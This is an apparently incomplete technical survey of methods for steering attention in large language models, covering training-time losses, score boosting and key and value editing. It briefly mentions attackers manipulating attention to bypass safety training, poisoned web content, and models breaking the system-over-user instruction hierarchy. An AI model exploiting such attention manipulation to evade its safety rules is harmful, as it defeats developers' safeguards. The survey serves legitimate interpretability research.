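# Steering attention in large language models: training-time, inference-time and activation-level methods

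## How attention works and where it can be changed

Attention steering techniques change how much a large language model draws on particular parts of its input. A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Nearly all such models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017). Inside a transformer, a component called attention carries information from earlier parts of the text to later ones. Steering adjusts this flow so that, for example, a safety rule at the top of a long conversation or a fact in the fifteenth of thirty documents has more effect on what the model writes.

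Researchers have tried to steer attention by retraining models, rewriting prompts, modifying the attention computation directly, and editing the vectors that attention takes as input and produces as output. Nearly all of their experiments use open-weight models with up to about 70 billion parameters. Most of the techniques need access to the model's internal values, which outside researchers don't have for the strongest commercial systems, so how far the results apply to those systems is mostly an open question.

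### Tokens, layers and heads

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original 2017 transformer, several thousand in many current models). This vector is the token's hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from them and adds it to them. A hidden state partway up the stack is therefore a running total of the initial vector and the earlier layers' updates. Many papers call this running total the residual stream.

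Each layer has two parts. Attention combines information across tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the final token into a score for every possible next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Each attention layer has several heads, which run in parallel and have separate learned parameters. The 2017 model had eight per layer, and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters has 1,024 across all its layers. Heads don't all serve the same function, so many steering methods begin with head selection, the choice of which heads to intervene on.

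### Queries, keys and values

For every token, a head multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of the current token and the key of an earlier token together determine how much the head takes from that earlier token. The value is what it takes. In symbols, for the current token $i$ and any token $j$ up to and including it:

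$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{n \le i} e^{s_{in}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the attention score, $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The middle formula, softmax, raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output $o_i$ is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight. A mask keeps later tokens out of both sums. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores smaller. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would make the weights so uneven that training could barely adjust them. Another learned matrix maps each head's output back to the size of a hidden state, and the layer adds the results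 from all its heads to the running total.

Softmax makes attention weights sum to one, so a token can gain attention only if others lose it. Softmax also exponentiates the scores, so adding a constant $B$ to a token's score multiplies its weight before normalization by $e^B$. Small additions can therefore change attention substantially.

Papers use these names inconsistently. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, use "attention scores" for the shares that come out of softmax. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, use the term for the numbers that go into it. From here on, a score is the number before softmax and an attention weight is the share after it. Both differ from the model's weights, which are the parameters learned in training and don't change from one prompt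 to the next.

### What one token contributes

The output formula multiplies each token's attention weight by its value vector, so a token with a large weight but a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in BERT, an early transformer for analysing text. The separator tokens that mark the ends of passages received large attention weights, but their vectors were short. The two factors tended to cancel, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between attention weight and vector length.

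Direction counts as well as length, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when a head adds them up. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, put everything into one expression for the contribution of token $j$:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

The tilde marks the value after the head's output matrix is applied, and $o_i$ is the output at the same stage. These contributions sum to one, as attention weights do, but they can be negative, so a token can receive attention and still push the output in the opposite direction. In the plotted Llama 3.1 8B heads, the first token of the text receives a large share of the attention but contributes very little.

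Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the sink's value vector is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head, across all the models it covers. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text. In its full-attention models, sinks among the image tokens took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output vector's length. Gemma-4's sliding-window layers, where attention reaches only nearby tokens, were an exception. The attention pattern looked the same there, but the sinks had value vectors of ordinary length and the pattern mattered to the output.

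### One prompt, and the places to intervene

An invented prompt makes the options concrete. The developer's system instruction is "Answer in English." The user's message includes the request "Answer in French" and a question about the capital of Poland. Just before the model writes its first word, one head gives 0.2 of its attention to the system instruction, 0.5 to the request for French and 0.3 to the remaining text, which includes the question. Its output is

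$$o = 0.2\,v_{\text{system}} + 0.5\,v_{\text{user}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{rest}}$$

where each $v$ is the attention-weighted average of the values in that stretch of text. Suppose that $v_{\text{system}}$ pushes the reply toward English with strength 1, that $v_{\text{user}}$ pushes it toward French with strength 1, and that $v_{\text{rest}}$ does neither. The head then pushes toward French with strength 0.3.

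The numbers in this example are made up, but this kind of failure does happen. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) plot the attention in one such case, where the reply opens with "Je". Attention is mostly on the user's instruction, especially in the later layers. The plot covers a single prompt, which they picked as representative.

A developer who wants English output can intervene at several points. The earliest is training, which can change the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. Different matrices might have produced 0.5 instead of 0.2 without any further intervention, but the change would apply to every prompt, including those where it is unwanted. The next point is the prompt. Repeating the instruction or putting asterisks around it will change the scores, but nobody can predict by how much.

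The next place to intervene is the attention scores. Adding 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) to the score of every token in the system instruction raises the instruction's total weight before normalization from 0.2 to 0.8. The weights now sum to 1.6, so normalizing them gives the system instruction 0.50, the request for French 0.31 and the remaining text 0.19. The head now pushes toward English with strength 0.19. Multiplying the system instruction's original attention weights by 4 and rescaling all the weights to sum to one gives the same result.

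Boosting the system instruction by a factor of 4 also reduces the attention on the remaining text, which includes the question, by more than a third. With a factor of 100, the system instruction would hold 96% of the attention and the remaining text under 2%, and the model might respond in perfect English without answering the question. Guardieiro and colleagues derive this failure, over-focus, in a simplified model of rule-following, from the same competition for attention that makes boosting work.

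Editing a token's key changes its attention scores indirectly. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is algebraically the same as adding a term to those scores. *PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this term depends on the current query, so the boost is larger at some positions in the text than at others.

Values behave differently because no softmax comes after them. Multiplying the system instruction's values by 4 changes the output to $0.8\,v_{\text{system}} + 0.5\,v_{\text{user}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{rest}}$. The other two terms don't change, which Zeng and colleagues count as an advantage over editing attention. But at a single position in a single head, both edits produce the same mixture, and the value edit's output is just 1.6 times as long as the attention edit's. The question still makes up a smaller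 part of the mixture than before.

After this point, the head has merged everything into one vector. A method can still add a steering vector, a fixed direction that makes some behaviour more likely (here, replying in English). But an edit to the head's output can no longer single out the system instruction and strengthen whatever behaviour it specifies. The same is true of the hidden state, which also mixes in the outputs of the other heads and the feed-forward networks. The final place to intervene is the output scores, where a method can raise the scores of tokens that the instruction makes more likely, but it has to run the model more than once to identify them.

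### The cache and FlashAttention

To generate each token, the model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These never change, because the mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so the software computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) steers the model by editing this cache. One edit affects every token the model writes afterwards, whereas edits to attention scores must be repeated for each new token. A developer can also prepare the cache entries for a fixed system prompt in advance and reuse them. In many recent models, including the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, several query heads share one set of keys and values, so an edit affects all of those heads and can't target just one.

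For a text of $N$ tokens, the full table of attention weights has $N^2$ entries per head, and on a graphics processor, moving the table in and out of main memory takes longer than the arithmetic. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids moving the table by processing the queries, keys and values in blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory. It keeps a running maximum and total so that softmax stays exact, and writes only the finished output back to main memory.

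Steering methods that edit attention scores or weights normally require the full table of them, which fast attention code never builds. Zeng and colleagues point out that these methods therefore fall back on slower code. Keys and values are computed before the fast code runs, so a method can edit them without changing that code.

### Three families of methods

Training-time methods change the model's weights, so the model attends differently from then on. From here on, "inference-time" refers only to methods that change the prompt, the attention scores or weights, or the output scores during a run, without editing the model's weights or internal vectors. Activation-level methods edit keys, values, head outputs or hidden states during a run.

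*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) sorts the wider field of model adaptation in a similar way: fine-tuning changes weights, prompting changes the input and steering changes activations. This scheme has no obvious place for edits to attention scores, although much of the work on attention steering makes such edits.

The labels "inference-time" and "activation-level" overlap because they describe when a method acts and where it acts. Editing a hidden state while the model runs fits both. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) called their method and paper *Inference-Time Intervention*, but correctly classed the method as activation editing, since it adds vectors to attention head outputs. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) defines inference-time steering itself as intervention on internal activations. Zeng and colleagues also use "inference time" in their title, and their method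 edits cached values.

So this report classifies methods by where they make the edit, whatever their papers call them. Key editing is hard to classify. Li, Niu and colleagues call it attention steering and contrast it with activation steering, which is reasonable because the edit works by changing attention scores. But a key is an internal vector, it can stay in the cache, and editing it doesn't interfere with FlashAttention. In practice, key editing is therefore closer to value editing than to arithmetic on scores, so it counts as activation-level. Prefix tuning, which trains extra keys and values while keeping the model itself frozen, doesn't fit neatly into any of the three families.

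### What people steer for

Most of these methods start from marked text, the part of the prompt that a user or developer wants the model to weigh more heavily. The choice of text depends on the aim, and different aims can conflict.

In safety applications, the marked text is usually a rule. Developers rely on an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank user instructions, and both outrank text from tools and documents. Open models often break this hierarchy. Zeng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B on a benchmark where the system message and the user make incompatible demands. Without steering, the models followed the system message in only 4% to 18% of cases. Attackers can also manipulate attention to get around safety training, as in work cited by Guardieiro and colleagues.

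A simpler aim is to improve task performance when nobody is attacking the model and it only has to follow instructions or find information in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked models to return an answer in JSON format, to replace "he" and "she" with "they" throughout a biography, and to name a person's occupation when only the first sentence stated it. They marked the instruction in the first two tasks and the informative sentence in the third.

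Factual recall, the remaining aim, can mean recalling a fact from the prompt or one that training stored in the model's weights. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) made the two conflict by telling 31 models a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asking for the capital. On average the models gave the memorised answer 30% of the time, and larger models tended to do so more often. Changing only the wording of the question could shift a model's reliance on memory by 80 percentage points or more, so a steering result based on one template may reflect the template more than the method.

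A model can also show low reliance on memory because it never memorised the fact. The smaller models in the study almost never gave the memorised author of a book, and when Fouilhé and colleagues asked without any conflicting statement, several did not know a single author. In the CounterFact test that Zhang and colleagues use, the prompt states both the old fact and the new one, so a model that gives the old answer may have taken it from its weights or from the prompt.

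Marking text helps only with recall from the prompt, since a fact stored in the weights has no tokens to mark. Activation-level methods can still try to draw out such facts. In LLaMA 7B, Li, Patel and colleagues found a 40% gap between the accuracy of the model's answers and that of a simple classifier that used the model's activations to tell true answers from false ones. They took this as a sign that the model contained information it wasn't using.

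Whether a model should rely on its context or on what it learned in training depends on the case. Argentina were the men's football world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before then should rely on a prompt that reports the result, but not on a web page that an attacker has filled with false statements. Raising attention to the context makes the model more likely to rely on both.

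## Whether attention weights show what influences the output

Raising the attention weight of a system instruction is useful only if the instruction then has more effect on the reply. Most attention steering assumes that a token with more attention has more influence. Researchers were already arguing about this assumption in 2019, when many papers presented heat maps of attention weights over a text as explanations of a model's decisions.

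### The debate over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested attention-based explanations on models that classify texts, answer questions about them, or judge whether one sentence follows from another. The main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a small recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer took a weighted sum of these hidden states, and a final layer turned the sum into a prediction.

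If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, but the agreement was weak. The average rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the output's sensitivity to that word was about 0.4 on sentences from film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts.

Jain and Wallace then shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the prediction. In many texts the prediction hardly moved, even when a single word had held most of the attention. They also searched for adversarial weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's prediction by at most 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was", but the model gave the review a 1% chance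 of being positive both times. Medical notes were a partial exception, because when a patient had diabetes, a few words in the note indicated the diagnosis, and moving attention off those words did change the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with its other parameters. Inserting different weights breaks that connection and doesn't show that any trained model would attend that way. The adversarial search also had a lot of freedom. The average film review had 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to preserve a single output.

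They proposed several tests of their own. In one, they retrained the classifiers with equal attention on every word. On a news dataset, this barely lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms), from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped the news datasets because shuffling attention proves little on a task that doesn't need it. On the diabetes notes, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

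In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the learned weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.863 with fixed equal attention weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.905 with fixed weights from the LSTM. So the LSTM's weights did contain information about which words mattered.

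They also trained complete adversarial models to copy the original predictions while attending differently. On film reviews, one such model scored 0.906, as good as the original, with clearly different attention. But the simpler network usually did poorly with adversarial weights, scoring only 0.700 on film reviews, although on a dataset about anemia it did as well with them as with the original weights. Learned attention can therefore be informative about a text even though a model can make the same prediction without it.

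Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explained why shuffling did so little. In these classifiers, the output score $z$ is a weighted average of the scores that the individual hidden states would produce:

$$z = w \cdot \sum_i \alpha_i h_i + b = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the parameters of the final layer, and the bracket is the score the model would give if word $i$ had all the attention. If every bracket has the same value, the attention weights can't affect the output, because they sum to one. Tutek and Šnajder plotted an example where this was nearly true: most words, including neutral ones, gave almost the same prediction as the whole sentence. A recurrent hidden state can contain information from the entire text, so the prediction may hardly depend on which hidden state gets the attention. When they added a training penalty that kept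 each hidden state close to its own word, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 on film-review sentences by 18 points, compared with 5 without the penalty.

All of this evidence comes from small recurrent classifiers, and the finding that attention hardly matters doesn't carry over to transformers. Attention is the only way a transformer moves information between words, whereas a recurrent network has another. A transformer also chooses among many thousands of possible next tokens, which leaves less room for different weights to give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that even among the recurrent models, shuffling the weights changed the output most on the most open-ended task, answering questions about news articles.

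Two lessons still apply. The hidden state at a word's position may contain information about much more than that word. Also, a method that edits a trained model's attention makes the kind of change Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to, since the remaining layers were never trained with the edited weights.

### Values differ in length and direction

In a transformer, a token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that in GPT-2, tokens with little attention can have much longer value vectors than tokens with a lot. For example, a token with an attention weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2, which is twice as long as a token with a value vector of length 1 could add with an attention weight of 1.

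Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how well attention weights predict tokens' contributions, as defined by the formula described in the previous section. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weight alone accounted for 45% of the variation in contribution among tokens after the first. Weight multiplied by relative length accounted for 58%, and weight multiplied by direction accounted for 83%. When they included the first token, attention weight alone accounted for less than 6%.

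These percentages partly follow from the definition, because the formula multiplies weight, length and direction. Their removal experiment is better evidence. They ranked tokens by several measures, set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, removing the tokens with the largest contributions worsened prediction the most. Ranking by raw attention weight was the least reliable.

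For steering, this means that the same boost can have a large effect on one token and almost none on another.

### Attention sinks

The extreme case is the attention sink, usually the first token. It gets a large attention weight even though its key, like its value, has a small norm. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) attributes this to the key's direction, which is nearly the same as that of other tokens' queries, so the dot product is large despite the small norm.

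Sinks give a head a way to do very little. A head has to distribute all of its attention even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows that a head's output can't be longer than the weighted average of its values' lengths, so a head that attends mostly to short values barely changes the hidden state. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the first token's value as zero, which lets the output be written as

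$$o_i \approx (1-\alpha_{i1}) \sum_{j=2}^{i} \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{i1}}\, v_j$$

The fractions are the attention weights recomputed without the sink. The factor in front acts as a gate, weakening the head's whole output as the sink receives more attention.

An attention sink changes the effect of a boost. Suppose a sink has 0.80 of a head's attention, a system instruction has 0.04 and the remaining text has 0.16. Multiplying the instruction's weight by 4 and normalizing gives 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14. The instruction gains about 0.10, more than four-fifths of it from the sink. The remaining text loses little, but the head becomes more active, with 0.29 of its attention on content instead of 0.20. In a head with a strong sink, a boost can therefore make a nearly inactive head more active as well as shift attention between passages.

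Removing an attention sink can harm the model. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value tends to point away from the other tokens' values (average cosine about −0.2, compared with 0.2 among the others), and *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* reports a similar pattern. Cunningham and Muça Cirone think the sink cancels the accumulated effect of many tiny attention weights. When they gradually shrank the sink's value to zero in Llama 3.1 8B, the model became steadily worse at predicting text. Sinks among image tokens seem safer to remove. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, removing them barely changed the output's direction in the full-attention models and changed none of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on one visual benchmark.

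### Information mixes across layers

After the first few layers, the hidden state at each token's position also contains information from earlier tokens, so a head that attends to that position draws on those tokens too. A head can therefore use a system instruction without attending to it directly, by attending to a later token whose hidden state contains information from the instruction.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) tested whether one word's contribution to the output can include information from another word. Its prompts name a subject and ask for one of its attributes. In "The capital of Poland is", the subject is "Poland" and the other words state the relation. The experiment stopped the earlier relation words from attending to the subject. This changed what the relation words contributed to the correct answer, so without the block they must have picked up some information about the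 subject. A heat map of attention weights would have attributed that information to the relation words.

Attention weights are probably a worse guide to influence in deeper models. In a preliminary test, Tutek and Šnajder stacked more recurrent layers under the attention layer. On full film reviews, shuffling attention lowered F1 by 13.4 points with one recurrent layer and by 1.4 points with three. Transformers mix information differently, but they have dozens of layers, so the same problem may apply to them.

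### Reading attention and changing it

An attention heat map shows, at best, a correlation between where the model attended and what it produced. Steering is an intervention, so the relevant evidence comes from experiments that change attention and measure how the output changes.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested an intervention that increased attention to function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks). Removing these tokens or inserting new ones had changed predictions in some models, which suggested that attending to them more might help. They added a constant to the tokens' attention scores in every head and layer, and the largest constant raised average attention to them by 16% to 24%. They report no reliable improvement in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The intervention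 may have harmed a 3-billion-parameter Llama, but that result comes from only two runs. In OPT-1.3B, losses at longer distances cancelled out gains at short ones.

Inserting a comma at a clause boundary did help in several models. Dangal and Shakya attribute this to the new comma's hidden state, which can collect information from the text before it, whereas boosting attention only increases the weight on existing hidden states.

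The null result is weaker than it looks. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight before normalization by about 7.4, so a rise of 16% to 24% is surprisingly small, and the paper confirms it only for tokens five positions back. In the paper's main comparison, the model whose attention fell faster with distance, the 1-billion-parameter Llama, was also worse at retrieval over long distances (58.5% against 84.0% for OPT), despite the paper's claim that the rate of this fall doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts. Function words are also an odd target. The experiment provides little evidence about boosting an instruction in selected heads.

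### Attention knockout

Attention knockout is a cleaner intervention that sets the attention scores between chosen pairs of tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. *Back to the Question* (2026) does this by editing the mask that normally hides later tokens, leaving the model's parameters and all other connections unchanged. If the output changes, the model was using information carried by the blocked connection.

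*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced the method to trace how a fact reaches the end of a prompt. In the Poland example, the model predicts "Warsaw" from the final token, so information about Poland has to reach that token through attention. Blocking the final token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J cut the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) used the same method on English and non-English prompts and found the large drops in layers 10 to 20.

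Blocking almost any connection could do some damage, because a knockout disturbs the model's computation. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore blocks other kinds of token pairs in the same layers as a control. If the control does as much harm, the original connection was no more important than the others.

Results also depend on what the experimenter disables. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) disabled whole components instead of individual connections. Disabling selected attention layers reduced its measure of recall by 31% in GPT-2 XL, 11% in a small Llama model and 8% in a small Qwen model, while disabling feed-forward layers reduced it by 70% to 89%. Yet testing the layers one at a time showed that early attention layers mattered a lot in Qwen.

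Knockout shows that a model needs a connection. It doesn't show that strengthening the connection would help. A model that already gets everything it can use from an instruction will fail when it can't see the instruction and gain nothing from seeing it more. (A later section describes a related test, which freezes attention scores while adding a steering vector.)

### Attention to instructions in robots

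Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) are unusually careful about the gap between attention weights and influence in *Beyond Linear Decodability*. They study world action models, which control robots by predicting future video together with the robot's movements. These models often fail to follow the instruction and instead repeat what they did in training. An obvious possible cause is too little attention to the instruction.

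Ji and colleagues measured how much attention image tokens gave to the words that distinguished one instruction from another in the same scene. Across 24 instructions and two versions of a model, the rank correlation between this attention and the robot's success rate was −0.01. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.25 to 0.21, so a modest relationship remains possible. Training on contrasting instructions raised success on grasping tasks from 11.1% in one version to 47.8% in the other, with no measurable change in attention to those words. In a third version with longer training, attention to them fell by 21%. However, image patches showing the requested object now gave the distinguishing words more attention relative to patches showing other objects.

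Ji and colleagues write that their comparisons "do not test whether directly reallocating attention would improve behavior", and that the lack of a correlation doesn't show that reallocating it would be ineffective.

They did run interventions on a different robot model, Motus, where high attention often came with little influence. Attention to the instruction peaked in layers 24 to 28, but replacing what those layers read from the instruction had a negligible effect on the robot's movements. The layers that mattered were 1 to 10. The part of Motus that plans movements gave 61% of its attention to tokens from a module that reads the scene and the instruction, but replacing that module's content with content from an unrelated scene preserved almost all of the instruction's effect. Still, redirecting attention in the early layers by swapping in another instruction's keys usually changed what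 the robot did. Most of these results come from the 6 of 87 instruction sets to which Motus responded at all, so they mostly describe cases where the instruction had an effect.

The amount of attention was a poor guide in these robots, then, but where attention went could matter a great deal.

### Assumptions to test

Attention steering depends on several assumptions, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

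The most basic assumption is that attention weight reflects how much text influences the output, at least for the marked text in the heads that a method edits. The evidence above suggests that this holds for some tokens and layers and fails badly for others. To test it, an experimenter has to change the attention and compare the outputs, ideally alongside an equally large change in attention to another part of the prompt.

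Many methods also assume that heads specialise, so that boosting the right few will strengthen an instruction without disturbing much else. Some heads do specialise, and *Summing Up the Facts* describes one that deals mainly with sports. But a method needs heads that also do the same job on prompts that weren't used to choose them. If the chosen heads do, editing them should work better than editing the same number of random heads, including on new tasks.

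Finally, steering requires knowing which text to emphasize, because emphasizing the wrong passage will make the answer worse even if the method works perfectly. A developer can mark a system instruction in advance, but finding the one relevant sentence in a long document may be most of the work. Ji and colleagues raised a robot's success rate from 3.8% to 53.0% on a set of picking tasks by strengthening the instruction signal in its hidden states, but they used ground-truth outlines to locate the requested object. An experiment like this measures how well steering works when the right target is already known.

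## Training a model on where it attends

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from doing what its developers want. The usual loss depends only on the model's output, so any pattern of attention will do if the output is right. A training-time method can steer attention by adding a second term that depends on the attention weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$$

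The factor $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. After training, the model runs on ordinary attention code, and nobody has to mark any text.

The attention term needs a target that specifies where the model should have attended, and finding one is difficult. Researchers have taken targets from human annotators, simple rules, the model's own answers and a second model with extra information.

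### Targets from human annotators

The obvious source of targets for attention is human annotation. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, 2025) used small recurrent classifiers like those in the debate over attention as explanation. The data were sentence pairs, social media posts and restaurant reviews in which annotators had highlighted the words that justified each label. The aim was to make the attention maps plausible to people without reducing accuracy.

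Training the attention weights directly on the highlights did not work in these models. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that highlights are yes-or-no marks, while attention weights have to sum to 1. If an annotator highlights five words, each has a target of 1, but five attention weights can't add up to 5. They instead supervised the scores before softmax. A sigmoid turned each score separately into a number between 0 and 1, so several words could be close to 1 at once. The classifier still used the softmax weights for its predictions.

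With this change, attention came closer to the highlights on all three datasets. Classification got worse on the sentence pairs, but not on the posts or the reviews. Nguyen and colleagues blame the annotation instructions, which led annotators to skip words that the two sentences shared. A classifier may well need those words to compare the sentences.

Direct supervision probably failed partly because of the form of the target. The same paper also trained attention weights directly on targets from a rule, and that often worked. The rule favoured nouns, verbs and adjectives, and its output summed to one, like attention. Training on these targets helped on two of the three datasets. On the reviews, it brought attention closer to the human highlights than training on the highlights did, although there the rule weighted words by how often annotators had highlighted them.

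Depth is a more serious obstacle for large language models. Plausible attention was harder to produce with every technique when the classifiers had three or five recurrent layers under the attention layer. Preliminary tests on models like BERT suggested that any single layer or head was unlikely to have attention that matched human judgement, which is to be expected because layers mix information.

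### Learning to Focus

Annotation is also expensive, and few datasets have it. *Learning to Focus* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the annotator with a larger model. The method builds on distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the output of a large one (the teacher). The teachers were a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the students had 1 to 3 billion parameters.

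The first step is to find the words that distract the student. The method takes training problems that the teacher solves and the student gets wrong. For each token in the prompt, it computes a gradient, which measures how strongly the model's loss responds to a small change in that token. It scales the gradients to run from 0 to 1 within each prompt, so that the two models are comparable, and subtracts:

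$$\Delta_i = \hat g_i^{\,\text{teacher}} - \hat g_i^{\,\text{student}}$$

A very low $\Delta_i$ means the student is sensitive to token $i$ but the teacher hardly is. The method also rescales these differences and flags tokens below a threshold. Thresholds between 0.05 and 0.15 worked best. A flagged token counts as a distraction only if both models answer correctly when it is removed.

Next, the method makes shortened copies of each problem, deleting one continuous stretch of distracting tokens at a time. Deleting them all at once did worse, probably because it left broken sentences.

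The student then trains on the original problem $X$ and the shortened one $X \setminus A$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(y \mid X)\,\|\,p_S(y \mid X)\big) + (1-\lambda)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(y \mid X\setminus A)\,\|\,p_S(y \mid X\setminus A)\big)$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the output distributions of the teacher and student, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Another version of the method also deletes distracting passages from the earlier part of the written solution.

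Guo and colleagues call this "causal attention distillation", but neither term in the loss contains an attention weight. They instead compare how sensitive the teacher and student are to each token, and Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agree only weakly with sensitivity. Using sensitivity may be a strength, because a measure of influence is a better guide than attention weights when the aim is to change which words influence the answer.

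The gains over ordinary distillation were modest but consistent. The average on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 34.7 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, from 50.3 to 53.2 for the 3-billion-parameter one, and from 60.4 to 62.5 for the Qwen student. Averages on programming benchmarks rose by 2.1 to 2.6 points. In a control, deleting the same number of random tokens gave worse results than ordinary distillation on two of the three mathematics benchmarks, which shows that the choice of tokens mattered.

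They also report that deleting the distracting tokens, before any training, raised the small models' accuracy by more than 20% on mathematics problems. This is less impressive than it looks, because the test included only problems that the student had already failed, so no change to the prompt could have lowered accuracy. The only evidence that training changed the student's attention is a heat map for a single problem.

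### Attention losses for image models

Researchers have tested losses that include attention weights mainly on models that take images as well as text. These models convert an image into tokens and attend to them as they do to words. They often attend too little to the image tokens and give the answer that usually goes with the question, so even the crude target of attending more to the image might help.

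*From Narrow to Panoramic Vision* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured attention from the user's text to image tokens, relative to its attention to tokens in the system message. Across ten models with about 7 billion parameters each, this ratio correlated at 0.96 with scores on visual mathematics problems. The models came from different training programmes, so the correlation could have many causes. Without any training, scaling up the image tokens' contribution and scaling down the system tokens' gave gains of only 1% to 2%.

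They then added two terms to the loss of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model for images and text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} - 0.15\,\log \bar\alpha_{\text{image}} + 0.15\,\log \bar\alpha_{\text{system}}$$

Each $\bar\alpha$ is the average attention weight on a token of that kind. The method computes the logarithms for each head in each layer, then averages them. Because of the logarithm, halving a head's attention to the system message lowers the loss by the same amount whether that attention falls from 40% to 20% or from 0.4% to 0.2%. The training pressure to ignore the system message therefore barely weakens as attention to it approaches zero.

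The two attention terms added 1.6 points to the average score on seven benchmarks. The model averaged 49.1 before this training, 51.0 after training on new reasoning examples that keep referring back to the image, and 52.6 with the attention terms added. A final stage of reinforcement learning, with a bonus for attending to the image in correct answers, raised the average to 56.1. Luo and colleagues credit the bonus, but their comparison doesn't include reinforcement learning without it, so the last 3.5 points may come mostly from the extra training.

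The system tokens probably include the attention sink, so some of the gain may come from heads becoming more active. The loss also does the opposite of what a developer wants when the system message contains safety rules. None of the seven benchmarks tests whether the model still follows such rules.

*Attend to Evidence* (2026) trains the model to attend to a more precise target, the image regions that annotators marked as evidence for the answer. It also tests whether the model relies on what it attends to. At the supervised layer, the test shifts attention from the evidence tokens to the other image tokens. A control run suppresses an equal amount of attention to tokens outside the evidence. If accuracy falls more in the test than in the control, the model was using the evidence. As with the other attention losses, the weight of the loss term has to be chosen carefully. Moderate values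 improved results on two visual benchmarks, while very large ones reduced accuracy.

### Reinforced Attention Learning

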